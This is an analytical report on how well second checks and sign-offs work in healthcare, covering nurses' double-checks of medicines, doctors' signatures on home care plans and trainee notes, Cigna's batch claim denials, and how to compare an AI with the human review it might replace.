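In an *independent check*, the second nurse works without seeing or hearing the first nurse's answer. She reads the original order, calculates the dose from the child's weight, and only then compares her result with what is in the syringe. In a *primed check*, the first nurse has already shared information that may steer her. One hospital medication safety officer thought many nurses ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?" A nurse who has just heard the word "morphine" is more likely to see morphine on the label. (The second pharmacist who verifies cancer drugs has a similar problem.)

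The officer's remark comes from *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026), a study of the written policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All 82 required two people to check at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 78% required it for all medicines given to children. Although 63% said the check must be independent, only 26% explained how to do that or why it matters. Of the 48 medication safety officers also surveyed for the study, only 4% said that practice always followed the policy.

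The second signature is meant to catch errors, but with controlled drugs it also helps to prevent theft, and a witness can do that without recalculating the dose.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces double-checking by nurses to the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. Suppose two nurses each miss 20% of faulty doses. If a fault that the first nurse misses is no harder than average for the second, the two together miss

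**20% × 20% = 4%**

If they miss exactly the same faults, they miss 20% together and the second nurse adds nothing.

Most real pairs will fall in between. Suppose that 80 of 100 faults are random slips, such as a miscalculation, and 20 come from a confusing label. Each nurse misses 5% of the slips and 80% of the label faults, which is again 20 faults out of 100. Together they miss almost none of the slips but about 13 of the label faults. The second check therefore catches about a third of the errors that one nurse would miss, whereas the simple calculation gives four fifths.

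This can happen even if the nurses never speak to each other. *Independent Double Checks* (2019), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American medication safety organisation, explains that a second person will rarely repeat a random slip but can easily be misled by the same badly designed package. Separating the nurses prevents priming but not errors caused by the package.

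People may also check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) points out that the theory of redundancy was developed for purely technical systems, where this doesn't happen. If working in a pair raised each nurse's miss rate from 20% to 45%, the two together would miss about 20%, no better than one nurse working alone.

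### What observers saw in Sydney

Between April and September 2016, Westbrook's team shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards of a 340-bed children's hospital. Seven trained observers recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 children, noting the drug, the amount, the route and what the second nurse did. A reviewer then compared these notes with the patients' charts to find errors, without knowing what kind of check each dose had received.

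Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The policy was unusually clear. It told nurses not to share details of the drug before or during the check, and it included a flow chart of the two roles. The observers recorded the following:

| Check performed | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

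An audit of signatures would have found compliance of at least 93%.

The researchers then compared errors in doses that had a full double-check, primed or independent, with errors in doses that did not. They did this separately for the 1,577 doses where the check was optional, of which nurses chose to double-check 416. An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less likely with a double-check:

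| | Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | Errors per 100 doses without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Check optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The error rates are high because the study counted every departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors in timing. Most of the errors counted would not harm a child. Their potential severity showed the same pattern, with no significant difference where the check was required.

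The result for required checks is weaker evidence than it may seem. Nurses skipped so few checks that the comparison group contained only 231 doses, some of which had received a partial check. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower odds of error to 21% higher. Nurses may also have skipped the check mainly for doses they found easy, which would hide some of its benefit. The study gives no sign that primed checks reduce errors much, but it doesn't show that they are useless. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work.

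The time these checks take is clearer. Each one took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for her. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts.

### Why chosen checks looked better

Errors were less common when nurses chose to check, even though nearly all the optional checks were also primed and only seven were independent. One possible reason is that a nurse who asks for a check often has a particular doubt, which her colleague can concentrate on. Two findings give this some support. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, and the improvement came mostly from dose errors, which fell from 29.0 to 17.3 per 100 doses.

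The circumstances may explain the difference instead. Nurses were more likely to choose a check when they weren't doing something else, and a nurse who can concentrate makes fewer errors with or without a colleague. The researchers adjusted for this and for 12 other characteristics of the nurses, patients and wards, but not for anything they hadn't recorded. For example, a conscientious nurse might ask for more checks and also make fewer mistakes on her own. Only random assignment could show whether the checks themselves made the difference.

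There may also be no real difference between the two results. Only one is statistically significant, but chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between their odds ratios, 0.71 and 0.89 (p is about 0.3). Westbrook argues that nurses should use their own judgement about when a dose needs a second check. That may well be right, but this comparison doesn't show it.

### Steps skipped and faults overlooked

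Simulations show in more detail what goes wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues asked 86 pairs of staff from the geriatric department of Lausanne's university hospital to prepare morphine and give it to a mannequin. The department requires an independent double-check for opioids. Assessors looked for seven things: separate checks of the patient, drug, dose, route and time; use of the original prescription and drug; and speaking aloud.

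The median pair did one of the seven checks. About half (48%) checked the dose, and fewer checked the drug (30%), the patient's identity (24%), the time (12%) or the route (9%). The staff knew that two assessors were watching them in these training sessions on safe administration, so everyday checks are unlikely to be more thorough.

The researchers had also planted four errors. Sixty percent of the pairs noticed that the patient's wristband didn't match the record, 63% that the bottle had expired, 55% that the cabinet held the wrong strength or form of morphine, and 55% that the patient had a recorded opioid allergy. These rates cover everything each pair did, from opening the cabinet to giving the drug, so they don't isolate the second check. Doctors made up 24 of the pairs, but the pairs of nurses and healthcare assistants also managed a median of one item.

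Nurses can also miss errors in the steps they do check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses came to double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it anyway, so a longer checklist would not have helped. Double-checking may work better on a quiet ward than in a frantic resuscitation.

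### The review and the reply

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Only seven of the studies compared errors with and without it, and none measured harm to patients. Hardly anyone had tested double-checking fairly, though the finding is often repeated as if double-checking had failed such a test.

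One trial assigned hospital units to double-check insulin injections or to follow the usual policy. Researchers counted errors from nurses' anonymous reports in the double-checking group and from patients' records in the other. People report only some of their errors, so double-checking would have looked better even if it did nothing. The apparent benefit also lost statistical significance once the analysis accounted for each nurse giving many injections.

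A larger trial from 1992 covered 129,234 doses on Australian geriatric wards and recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the trial's researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered. The difference is one recorded error in about 1,160 doses, so at 6.4 minutes per check, preventing one would take over 120 hours of nursing time. However, the trial relied on charts and incident reports, so the checks may have prevented many errors that nobody recorded.

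The best evidence in the review for double-checking came from two other studies. In a Finnish hospital, observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses, and the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double-check. This was an observational study, so the questions about the Sydney results apply here too. The other was a simulation, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, in which 43 pairs of nurses met two planted errors:

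| Planted error | Single check | Double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% found it | 33% found it |
| Wrong vial | 54% found it | 100% found it |

These differences are large, but the trial was so small that the result for the dose error could be chance. Koyama and colleagues also note that the double-checking group gave insulin, which nurses may treat with more care than the other group's drug, the sedative midazolam. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had begun to suspect an error.

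In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* (2019), ISMP defended double-checking by arguing that all seven comparisons in the review had found fewer errors with a double-check. That isn't quite right, because in one comparison, covering 12 rural hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double-check, compared with 16 of 23 after a single check. ISMP's better argument is that it has only ever recommended double-checking for a few tasks where an error could be catastrophic, which most of the studies didn't test.

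ISMP also says that independent checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Both of the studies it lists with a 95% rate come from pharmacy work, so they are weak evidence about nurses at a bedside. The same list includes a more useful study, a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for wrong-patient errors. Nurses found 15% of them with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identifiers.

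Evidence in favour also comes from two intensive care units in Rio de Janeiro. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found missed antibiotic doses in 11 of 260 prescriptions that nurses had double-checked and in 27 of 192 that they had not. The rate was 70% lower for the double-checked prescriptions, although the article describes this as a 30% reduction. Staff on a hectic shift may both skip the check and miss the dose, so the check may explain only part of the difference.

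### A randomised trial of independent checks

Westbrook's team tested independent checks directly in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026). In 41 simulations lasting two hours each, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines containing planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes as an independent pair. The order was random. These are the shares of errors they detected:

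| Nurses | Single check | Independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

So the independent check did catch more, but the gain was confined to experienced nurses. The drop among newer nurses could be chance.

A nurse checking alone missed 33.7% of the errors. If two nurses' misses were unrelated, a pair would miss 0.337 × 0.337, or 11.4%. The pairs missed 22.3%, about twice as many. Either the same errors were hard for both nurses, or each nurse checked less carefully in a pair. Less careful checking would be enough to explain the result if each nurse in a pair missed 47% of the errors, since 0.47 × 0.47 is about 22%.

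The trial found signs of the second explanation. Newer nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. According to Westbrook's article, nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. This must refer to each individual nurse, because the pairs together found more errors than nurses working alone.

Real checks probably catch a smaller share than these figures suggest. The simulations included 640 chances to detect an error in 1,160 doses, and people find more faults when faults are common. The independent check also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines, and most of the nurses said it wasn't feasible on a busy ward.

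### Training and redesign

Hospitals have tried to make nurses check more reliably. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies, of which only four tested a way to improve adherence:

- An American rehabilitation unit gave nurses stickers to co-sign for insulin, along with training and posters. Documented double-checks rose from 35% to 72%.
- A Malaysian neonatal unit retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure. Covert observers found that counterchecks of drug calculations fell from 79% to 5%.
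- An American children's hospital built a two-person check of infusion pumps into the pause that staff already take before a procedure. The check went from 0% to 90% of cases, and staff corrected four programming errors before the drug reached a patient.
- A Chinese hospital combined a double-check rule with barcode scanning and audits, and reported 100% adherence from inspections and nursing records.

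The first and last results come largely or entirely from records, and the Sydney nurses would also have scored well if judged by their records. Stickers can double the number of signatures even if nobody checks the syringes more carefully. Of the four, only the pump check has evidence that it caught errors, though the hospital didn't count how many it missed.

In the Malaysian study, the researchers attributed the fall mainly to a shortage of second nurses and a reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues, neither of which a lecture can fix. Across the 14 studies, nurses skipped checks for similar reasons, including interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medication rooms. Junior nurses also hesitated to ask senior ones.

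Zhao and colleagues recommend making checks truly independent. They cite the 2019 review as showing that independent checks detect more dosing errors than primed ones, but none of the studies in that review compared the two. The case for independence still rests mostly on reasoning about bias and on the 2026 trial, which compared independent checks with single checks and did not test primed ones.

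### Dropping the second nurse

Westbrook also describes an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and nearly 38,000 doses, researchers found no significant change in reported medication errors, deaths or length of stay. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove the check did nothing, because the error count depended on staff reporting their own mistakes, and most errors don't affect whether a child survives or how long she stays.

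Researchers in England are preparing a stronger test. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for six services in three hospital trusts to replace routine double-checks with a careful single check. A nurse could still ask a colleague about a specific point, such as a difficult calculation. Observers will record doses before and after the change, but this first study is meant only to find out whether the approach is workable, and a randomised trial would follow.

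## What does a doctor's signature on other people's work certify?

Doctors sign many documents that other people have prepared, including home care plans, trainees' notes and insurers' refusals to pay. The signature makes the doctor answerable for the document and often determines who gets paid, but it is weak evidence that the doctor examined the case. In an American survey, nearly half of doctors reported spending less than a minute on a home care plan before certifying it. Internal records suggest that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed denials in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, a figure the company disputes.

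### Home care plans

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays for nurses and therapists to visit patients at home. An agency provides the visits, and a doctor has to certify that the patient is homebound and needs the planned services. The agency and the doctor typically exchange the plan by fax or mail, on a form called the CMS-485. (Since 2020, nurse practitioners and physician assistants have been able to certify plans too.)

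*Interactions Between Physicians and Skilled Home Health Care Agencies* (Boyd, Leff and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of a national random sample of doctors in fields such as family medicine and geriatrics. Of the 1,005 respondents who provided patient care, 72% had certified at least one home health care plan in the past year. When asked how long they spent reviewing the form, 47% reported less than a minute and 21% reported at least two minutes. About 80% rarely or never changed an order, and 78% rarely or never contacted the agency's staff with questions.

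Only 53% of the doctors replied, and they estimated their own review times. Doctors have some reason to exaggerate how carefully they read, and those with little interest in home care may not have replied. The true share who spend less than a minute could therefore be higher than 47%, though people also judge short times badly.

Like any approval rate, the rarity of changes doesn't show on its own how carefully doctors checked, since the agencies' plans may have been good. Boyd and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the form "does not meaningfully engage physicians". Its layout may be part of the reason. According to I.M. Matters' *Improvements needed in communication between physicians, home health care workers* (2018), doctors asked for larger type, shorter orders and highlighting of the key clinical information.

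### Knowing the patient without checking the plan

An earlier federal survey gives a more favorable picture. The US health department's Office of Inspector General sent questionnaires to 600 doctors who had recently signed plans for at least two patients (*The Physician's Role in Medicare Home Health 2001*, 2001). Of the 349 who replied, 97% said they had some familiarity with most of the patients whose plans they signed. Medicare's payment records support their answers, showing that 85% of patients had seen the signing doctor at least once in the year before their home care began.

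Both surveys can be right, because one asked about the patient and the other about the form. A doctor who saw the patient last week may need only a minute to confirm that the plan makes sense. But a doctor can know a patient for years without knowing whether she still leaves the house. The inspectors asked doctors what they thought Medicare expected of them and what they could actually do:

| Task | Believed Medicare expected it | Believed they could do it |
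|---|---|---|
| Ensure the plan contains only medically necessary services | 83% | 48% |
| Ensure the patient is homebound | 59% | 26% |

Many doctors were also unsure what they were certifying, so more time with the form would not have helped them much. Thirty-eight percent were unclear about Medicare's criteria for "homebound", and about half about its definition of medical necessity.

The signature also tended to come late. Only 21% of the doctors started services by signing the plan. About half started them with a verbal order and just under a quarter with a prescription, and both groups signed the finished plan later. A doctor who finds a needless service at that point can cancel only the remaining visits.

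### Errors that remained after the signature

The inspectors also describe audits of home care claims from California, Illinois, New York and Texas. In 1996, auditors reported that 40% of the services they sampled did not meet Medicare's payment rules. Some services were unnecessary, some went to patients who weren't homebound, and others lacked a valid doctor's order or supporting documents. Most doctors had relied on the agency to decide whether the patient was homebound, and the auditors suggested that doctors' inadequate involvement was a leading cause of the errors.

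Like the error rates for filled prescriptions, this figure counts only the errors left at the end of the process, so it doesn't show what share of errors the check caught. It does show that certification was poor evidence that the services in a plan met the rules.

A follow-up audit in 1998 found faults in 19% of services, which accounted for 30% of payments. The government had meanwhile stepped up its campaign against fraud and limited payments to agencies, so the improvement doesn't show that doctors had begun to read more carefully.

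### Trainees' notes

In teaching hospitals, trainee doctors (residents) write many of the notes, and the senior doctor responsible for the patient (the attending) often co-signs them. American rules differ on what that co-signature proves.

Under the rules for veterans' hospitals, it implies that the attending has reviewed the note and agrees with it unless he or she adds a comment to the contrary. The Veterans Health Administration's *Resident Supervision* (2007), a reference card for staff, sets out when this is enough to document supervision:

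| Situation | Is a co-signature enough on its own? |
|---|---|
| New hospital admission | No, the attending must see the patient and write a note or addendum |
| Continuing hospital care | Yes |
| First outpatient visit | No |
| Return outpatient visit | Yes |
| Emergency department | No |

The rules require more checking when no senior doctor is likely to know the patient yet. This makes sense because a note contains only what the trainee noticed. An attending reading it can spot a wrong dose or a diagnosis that doesn't fit the test results, but even careful reading will almost never reveal something the trainee missed, such as a lump they failed to feel.

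Medicare took a stricter view in guidance from the early 2000s, quoted in Internal Medicine Coding Alert's *CMS Educates Teaching Physicians on Documentation Requirements*. It did not accept a legible countersignature on the trainee's note, or phrases such as "Rounded, Reviewed, Agree". Medicare said nobody could tell from them whether the teaching doctor had been present, evaluated the patient or had any part in planning the care.

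The veterans' system runs its own hospitals, and its rule is meant to record that somebody supervised the trainee. Medicare pays the teaching doctor for a service, so its rule is meant to show that the doctor took part in it. A doctor could read a note closely and sign it honestly without meeting Medicare's test.

Requiring a statement as well as a signature doesn't necessarily produce more scrutiny. Under the University of Toledo's *Documentation Standards* (2020), attendings at its medical centre generally have to countersign trainees' notes with an approved standard statement of what the attending did. If software can insert that statement with a click, it proves little more than a signature does. In some situations, the veterans' rules also accept a trainee's own note that the attending agreed with the plan, so the evidence of supervision comes from the person being supervised.

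### Nurse practitioners and physician assistants

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants examine patients, diagnose and prescribe, usually under an agreement with a doctor. At Toledo they don't need a doctor's co-signature for work within their scope of practice. A trainee's admission history and examination needs the attending's co-signature within 24 hours, but a nurse practitioner can complete the same document alone.

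When one of these clinicians admits a patient, however, the supervising or collaborating doctor must be told beforehand and must later certify the admission order. The notice gives the doctor a chance to object before the admission. The doctor can certify the order at any time before the patient goes home, which is too late to prevent an unnecessary admission.

None of these rules includes a measured catch rate, so they don't show whether a trainee's note benefits from a co-signature or whether a nurse practitioner's note would. Hospital access logs could help answer this. They can show whether the attending opened the note and the test results before signing, though they don't record any discussion of the patient on the ward round.

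A hospital could also compare each note before and after co-signature. Reviewers would have to separate corrections to the patient's care from changes made for billing, such as an added attestation. A randomised trial that dropped the co-signature for some low-risk notes could test whether co-signing protects patients.

### Cigna's batch denials

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctor's signature therefore approves a refusal, and a catch is an unjustified denial that the doctor spots and declines to sign.

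In March 2023, ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum, described Cigna's PXDX system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considers it appropriate. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a company doctor, known as a medical director. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without seeing patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

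According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At two minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 10,000 hours, or nearly 30 doctors working full time for the two months.

The doctors could have reviewed a few claims carefully, but the average leaves time for very few. If they had spent all of those 100 hours on just 1% of the claims, they would have had two minutes for each and no time for the other 99%.

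Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also stressed that the reviews took place after treatment, so they denied payment rather than care. In ProPublica's follow-up that May, Cigna added that it had passed any savings on to its clients. ProPublica replied that Cigna had provided no evidence of how much it saved or passed on.

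Cigna's lawyers later called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). They said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could then approve the denial. This description doesn't mention the patient's medical record. If the directors saw only those items, they could catch a claim that the software had matched to the wrong policy, but not one where the reason for the test was in the patient's history.

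One of the denied claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the blood test that revealed his vitamin D deficiency, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid after an independent doctor examined his record and found the test justified.

A single case can't show how many denials were wrong, and neither can appeals, because few people appeal. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PXDX denials, which would leave the other 95% unexamined.

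The chair of a congressional committee pointed to Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to standard Medicare. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, so at least 16% of the refusals were overturned. Neither percentage can be applied to PXDX, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal and these decisions were about future treatment. To estimate PXDX's error rate, doctors would have to re-review a random sample of its denied claims using the patients' records.

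### The lawsuit over PXDX

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, arguing that software had decided whether their care was medically necessary, although their health plans promised that a medical director would decide. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead. It held that Cigna could not read the promise as permitting an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

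The court also considered a California law that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. It found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. At this stage a court must assume the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the reviews were that short.

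The patients lost their legal claim for the unpaid benefits. According to Cigna, they could not point to anything in their plans that required it to cover their insurance claims. The surviving legal claims concern how Cigna made its decisions. An insurer could break a promise of medical review even if every denial were correct.

Three of the six patients had most or all of their case dismissed because Cigna provided evidence that PXDX had not handled their claims. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the lawsuit is named. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

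The case is still some way from a verdict. In a *Joint Stipulation* of August 2026, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and proposed 29 October as the deadline for the patients' request to represent a wider class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

### State laws on AI and coverage

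State legislatures have begun to regulate AI in coverage decisions, according to *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (PYMNTS, 2026). Connecticut announced rules for state employees' health plans in September 2026, and the state's comptroller wants legislators to adopt similar rules for every plan the state regulates (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). In October, *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) listed laws from states including California and Rhode Island.

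Depending on how they define AI, laws that apply only to AI may not cover a system like PXDX, which Cigna built more than a decade ago around a list of procedures and diagnoses. California's requirement that a licensed professional make the decision applies whatever software the insurer uses, but it leaves courts to decide how much a doctor must do before the decision counts as the doctor's own.

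State laws also have limited reach because federal law overrides many state rules on employers' benefit plans, though not those that regulate insurance.

### What a signature does when nobody reads

A signature can have effects even if the signer catches no errors. In home care, it assigns responsibility. According to the inspectors' 2001 report, doctors could face serious penalties for knowingly certifying something false or signing with reckless disregard for the truth, but not for honest mistakes. Only a quarter of the doctors surveyed understood this, and 41% thought they were liable for any inappropriate certification.

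Fear of liability may encourage doctors to read more carefully, but it can't help them find a fault they can't see. Just 26% believed they could ensure that a patient was homebound. Some doctors' groups and agencies reported that doctors had become less willing to sign at all after a federal warning about fraud. Their reluctance might have stopped some improper claims, but it might also have delayed care for patients who needed it.

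An agency's full payment also depended on the doctor's signature. Under the payment system that Medicare introduced in 2000, an agency could collect 60% of its estimated payment for a 60-day period at the start, but needed the signed plan to receive the rest. A refusal to sign could cost the agency a large sum, which gave agencies a reason to avoid plans that a doctor might reject. That incentive probably weakened once agencies learned that a doctor signed everything.

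A required signature can also give the doctor a right to be consulted. The doctor learns from the home care form what the agency intends to do, and the notice before an admission at Toledo gives the doctor time to object. Most doctors may rarely ask for changes, but about a fifth of those in the 2018 survey changed orders more than rarely. Without the signature requirement or some other form of notice, these doctors might not learn of a plan in time to correct it.

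Finally, a required review can protect people by making it expensive to deny their claims. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involved review by a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often easier to pay for cheap tests. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

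At that price, individual reviews would have cost Cigna more than they saved, so it had paid these claims without having a doctor read them. The requirement for a doctor's review had therefore protected these patients, until batch signing let Cigna get a doctor's signature without paying for individual reviews.

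## How should an AI be compared with the check it would replace?

An organisation that wants an AI to take over a sign-off should compare the AI with the human check as people actually do it. In a fair test, the AI and the humans judge the same cases from the same information, the humans work under ordinary conditions, and somebody else decides which cases were really faulty. Scoring the AI on how often it agrees with the humans is a mistake, because a system that repeats their errors will score well.

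Breast screening comes closest to a real comparison of this kind. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, screening with AI support found a larger share of cancers than pairs of radiologists did without it, with about the same number of false alarms.

### A worked example

Suppose a health service receives 10,000 repeat prescription requests, of which 200 are unsafe. The figures are invented, and the human check is weaker than in the earlier example. Doctors catch 20% of the unsafe requests and wrongly stop 1% of the sound ones. An AI catches 60% and wrongly stops 3%. The people who wrote the rule requiring a doctor's approval assumed doctors would catch 95% of unsafe requests. For simplicity, the example assumes that every catch leads to effective action.

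| | Unsafe requests caught | Unsafe requests passed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors as practised | 40 | 160 | 98 |
| AI | 120 | 80 | 294 |
| Doctors as written | 190 | 10 | Not stated |

The AI halves the number of unsafe requests that get through. It falls well short of the rule, but so do the doctors.

The AI also stops 196 more sound requests than the doctors do, or about 2.5 for each extra unsafe request it catches. That may be worthwhile if the unsafe requests are dangerous and the delays are short.

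The AI catches more unsafe requests than the doctors partly because it flags more, but mostly because it is better at telling unsafe requests from sound ones. It stops 414 requests and the doctors stop 138, with 29% of the stops justified in both cases. But d′, which measures how well a reviewer tells unsafe requests from sound ones, is about 2.1 for the AI and 1.5 for the doctors. If the doctors stopped 3% of sound requests, as the AI does, signal detection theory predicts that they would catch about 35% of the unsafe ones, or 69 requests. Flagging more therefore explains only about 29 of the AI's 80 extra catches, and its better judgment explains the other 51.

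### The same cases and the same information

If the doctors and the AI handle different requests, any difference in their results may come from the requests. A pilot that gives the AI only routine renewals of low-risk drugs will make it look good. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns in its guidance on diagnostic tests that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it is in use. The service can avoid this by running the AI silently on requests doctors are already deciding, as the Mayo Clinic did with its order-checking software.

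The AI and the human reviewer should also have the same information. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and access to tools. For a sign-off, the information should also be as scattered as it is at work. A test that puts the high potassium result at the top of a one-page summary makes doctors look better than they are at work, where they normally have to open another screen to find it. A test on anonymous records makes a doctor who knows the patient look worse.

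The AI needs the record as it stood when the doctor decided. If the file also contains a hospital admission from the following week, the AI can work backwards from the harm to the unsafe prescription.

### Ordinary working conditions

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured how much test conditions can affect the share of cancers that radiologists miss. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the routine work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a test session of about three hours and missed 12%. About 1% of the routine cases had cancer, compared with half of the test cases. The rarity of cancer in routine work probably explains much of the gap, although the radiologists also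 knew that the test session wasn't real work.

An AI that missed 20% of those cancers would beat the radiologists at work and lose to them in the test session.

Test conditions can also make people look worse. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists performed better in the clinic than when they reread mammograms from the clinic for a study. One possible reason is that a mistake in a study harms nobody. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a similar pattern in a review of 16 studies. In reader studies, where radiologists interpret a prepared set of images, AI scored 0.87 on average and radiologists scored 0.81 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AI and radiologists performed similarly when researchers instead used the radiologists' original decisions from real screening programmes.

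Test conditions can help or hurt the humans, so we can't correct for them by assuming that they always do one or the other. It is safer to use decisions that doctors made in their normal queue, ideally before they knew anyone would compare them with an AI.

### Who decides the right answer

The doctors and the AI must both be scored against a judgement that comes from neither of them, which the FDA calls a *reference standard*. Where none exists, the FDA says a panel of experts may be able to construct one. The panel should settle its criteria without using the AI's results, ideally before the study starts. For prescriptions, its members should examine the full record without knowing who stopped the request.

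Examining all 10,000 requests this thoroughly would be expensive. The FDA suggests applying the reference standard to every case where the two methods disagree and to a random sample of those where they agree. Suppose the doctors' and the AI's decisions in the example are independent among the unsafe requests and among the sound ones. The doctors and the AI would then disagree on 498 requests, both stop another 27, and both approve the remaining 9,475, including 64 unsafe ones.

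Skipping the requests that both the AI and the doctors approved would inflate both catch rates. The panel would know of only 136 unsafe requests, so the AI's catch rate would come out at 88% instead of 60%, and the doctors' at 29% instead of 20%. The finding that the AI catches three times as many as the doctors would still be correct, but patients would think the AI misses about one unsafe request in eight when it misses two in five.

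The test also has to be large. A sample of 1,000 requests would contain about 20 unsafe ones, and the AI would catch about 12 of them. That result would be compatible with a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%. With all 10,000 requests, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%.

### Severity

An AI can catch more errors in total than doctors do and still miss more of the most serious ones. Suppose 20 of the 200 unsafe requests could kill the patient or cause lasting injury. The doctors catch 10 of these and 30 of the other 180, while the AI catches 8 and 112. The totals are still 40 for the doctors and 120 for the AI, but the AI misses 12 of the most dangerous requests and the doctors miss 10.

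A difference of two in 20 could easily be due to chance. To find out, the service would need a larger number of dangerous requests, which it could create by seeding errors. It should also grade needless stops by their potential harm, since delaying epilepsy drugs can do far more harm than delaying hay fever tablets.

### Why agreement is a bad score

Agreement with human reviewers is easy to measure because the reviewers' decisions are treated as correct, so no expert panel is needed. It is part of the evidence on Utah's prescription AI. In the example, however, the doctors are wrong about 258 requests, approving 160 unsafe ones and stopping 98 sound ones. An AI that decides any of these correctly gets a lower agreement score.

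| System | Unsafe requests caught | Needless stops | Agreement with the doctors | Share of the doctors' stops it also makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98.6% | 0% |
| Makes no mistakes | 200 | 0 | 97.4% | 29% |
| The AI | 120 | 294 | 95.0% | 20% |

A program that approves everything agrees with the doctors in 98.6% of cases, because the doctors approve 9,862 of the 10,000 requests. A system that makes no mistakes agrees with them less often than that. The AI has the lowest agreement rate, although it catches three times as many unsafe requests as the doctors do. If its decisions and theirs are independent within the unsafe and sound groups, they agree on 88 unsafe requests and about 9,414 sound ones, or 95.0% of the total.

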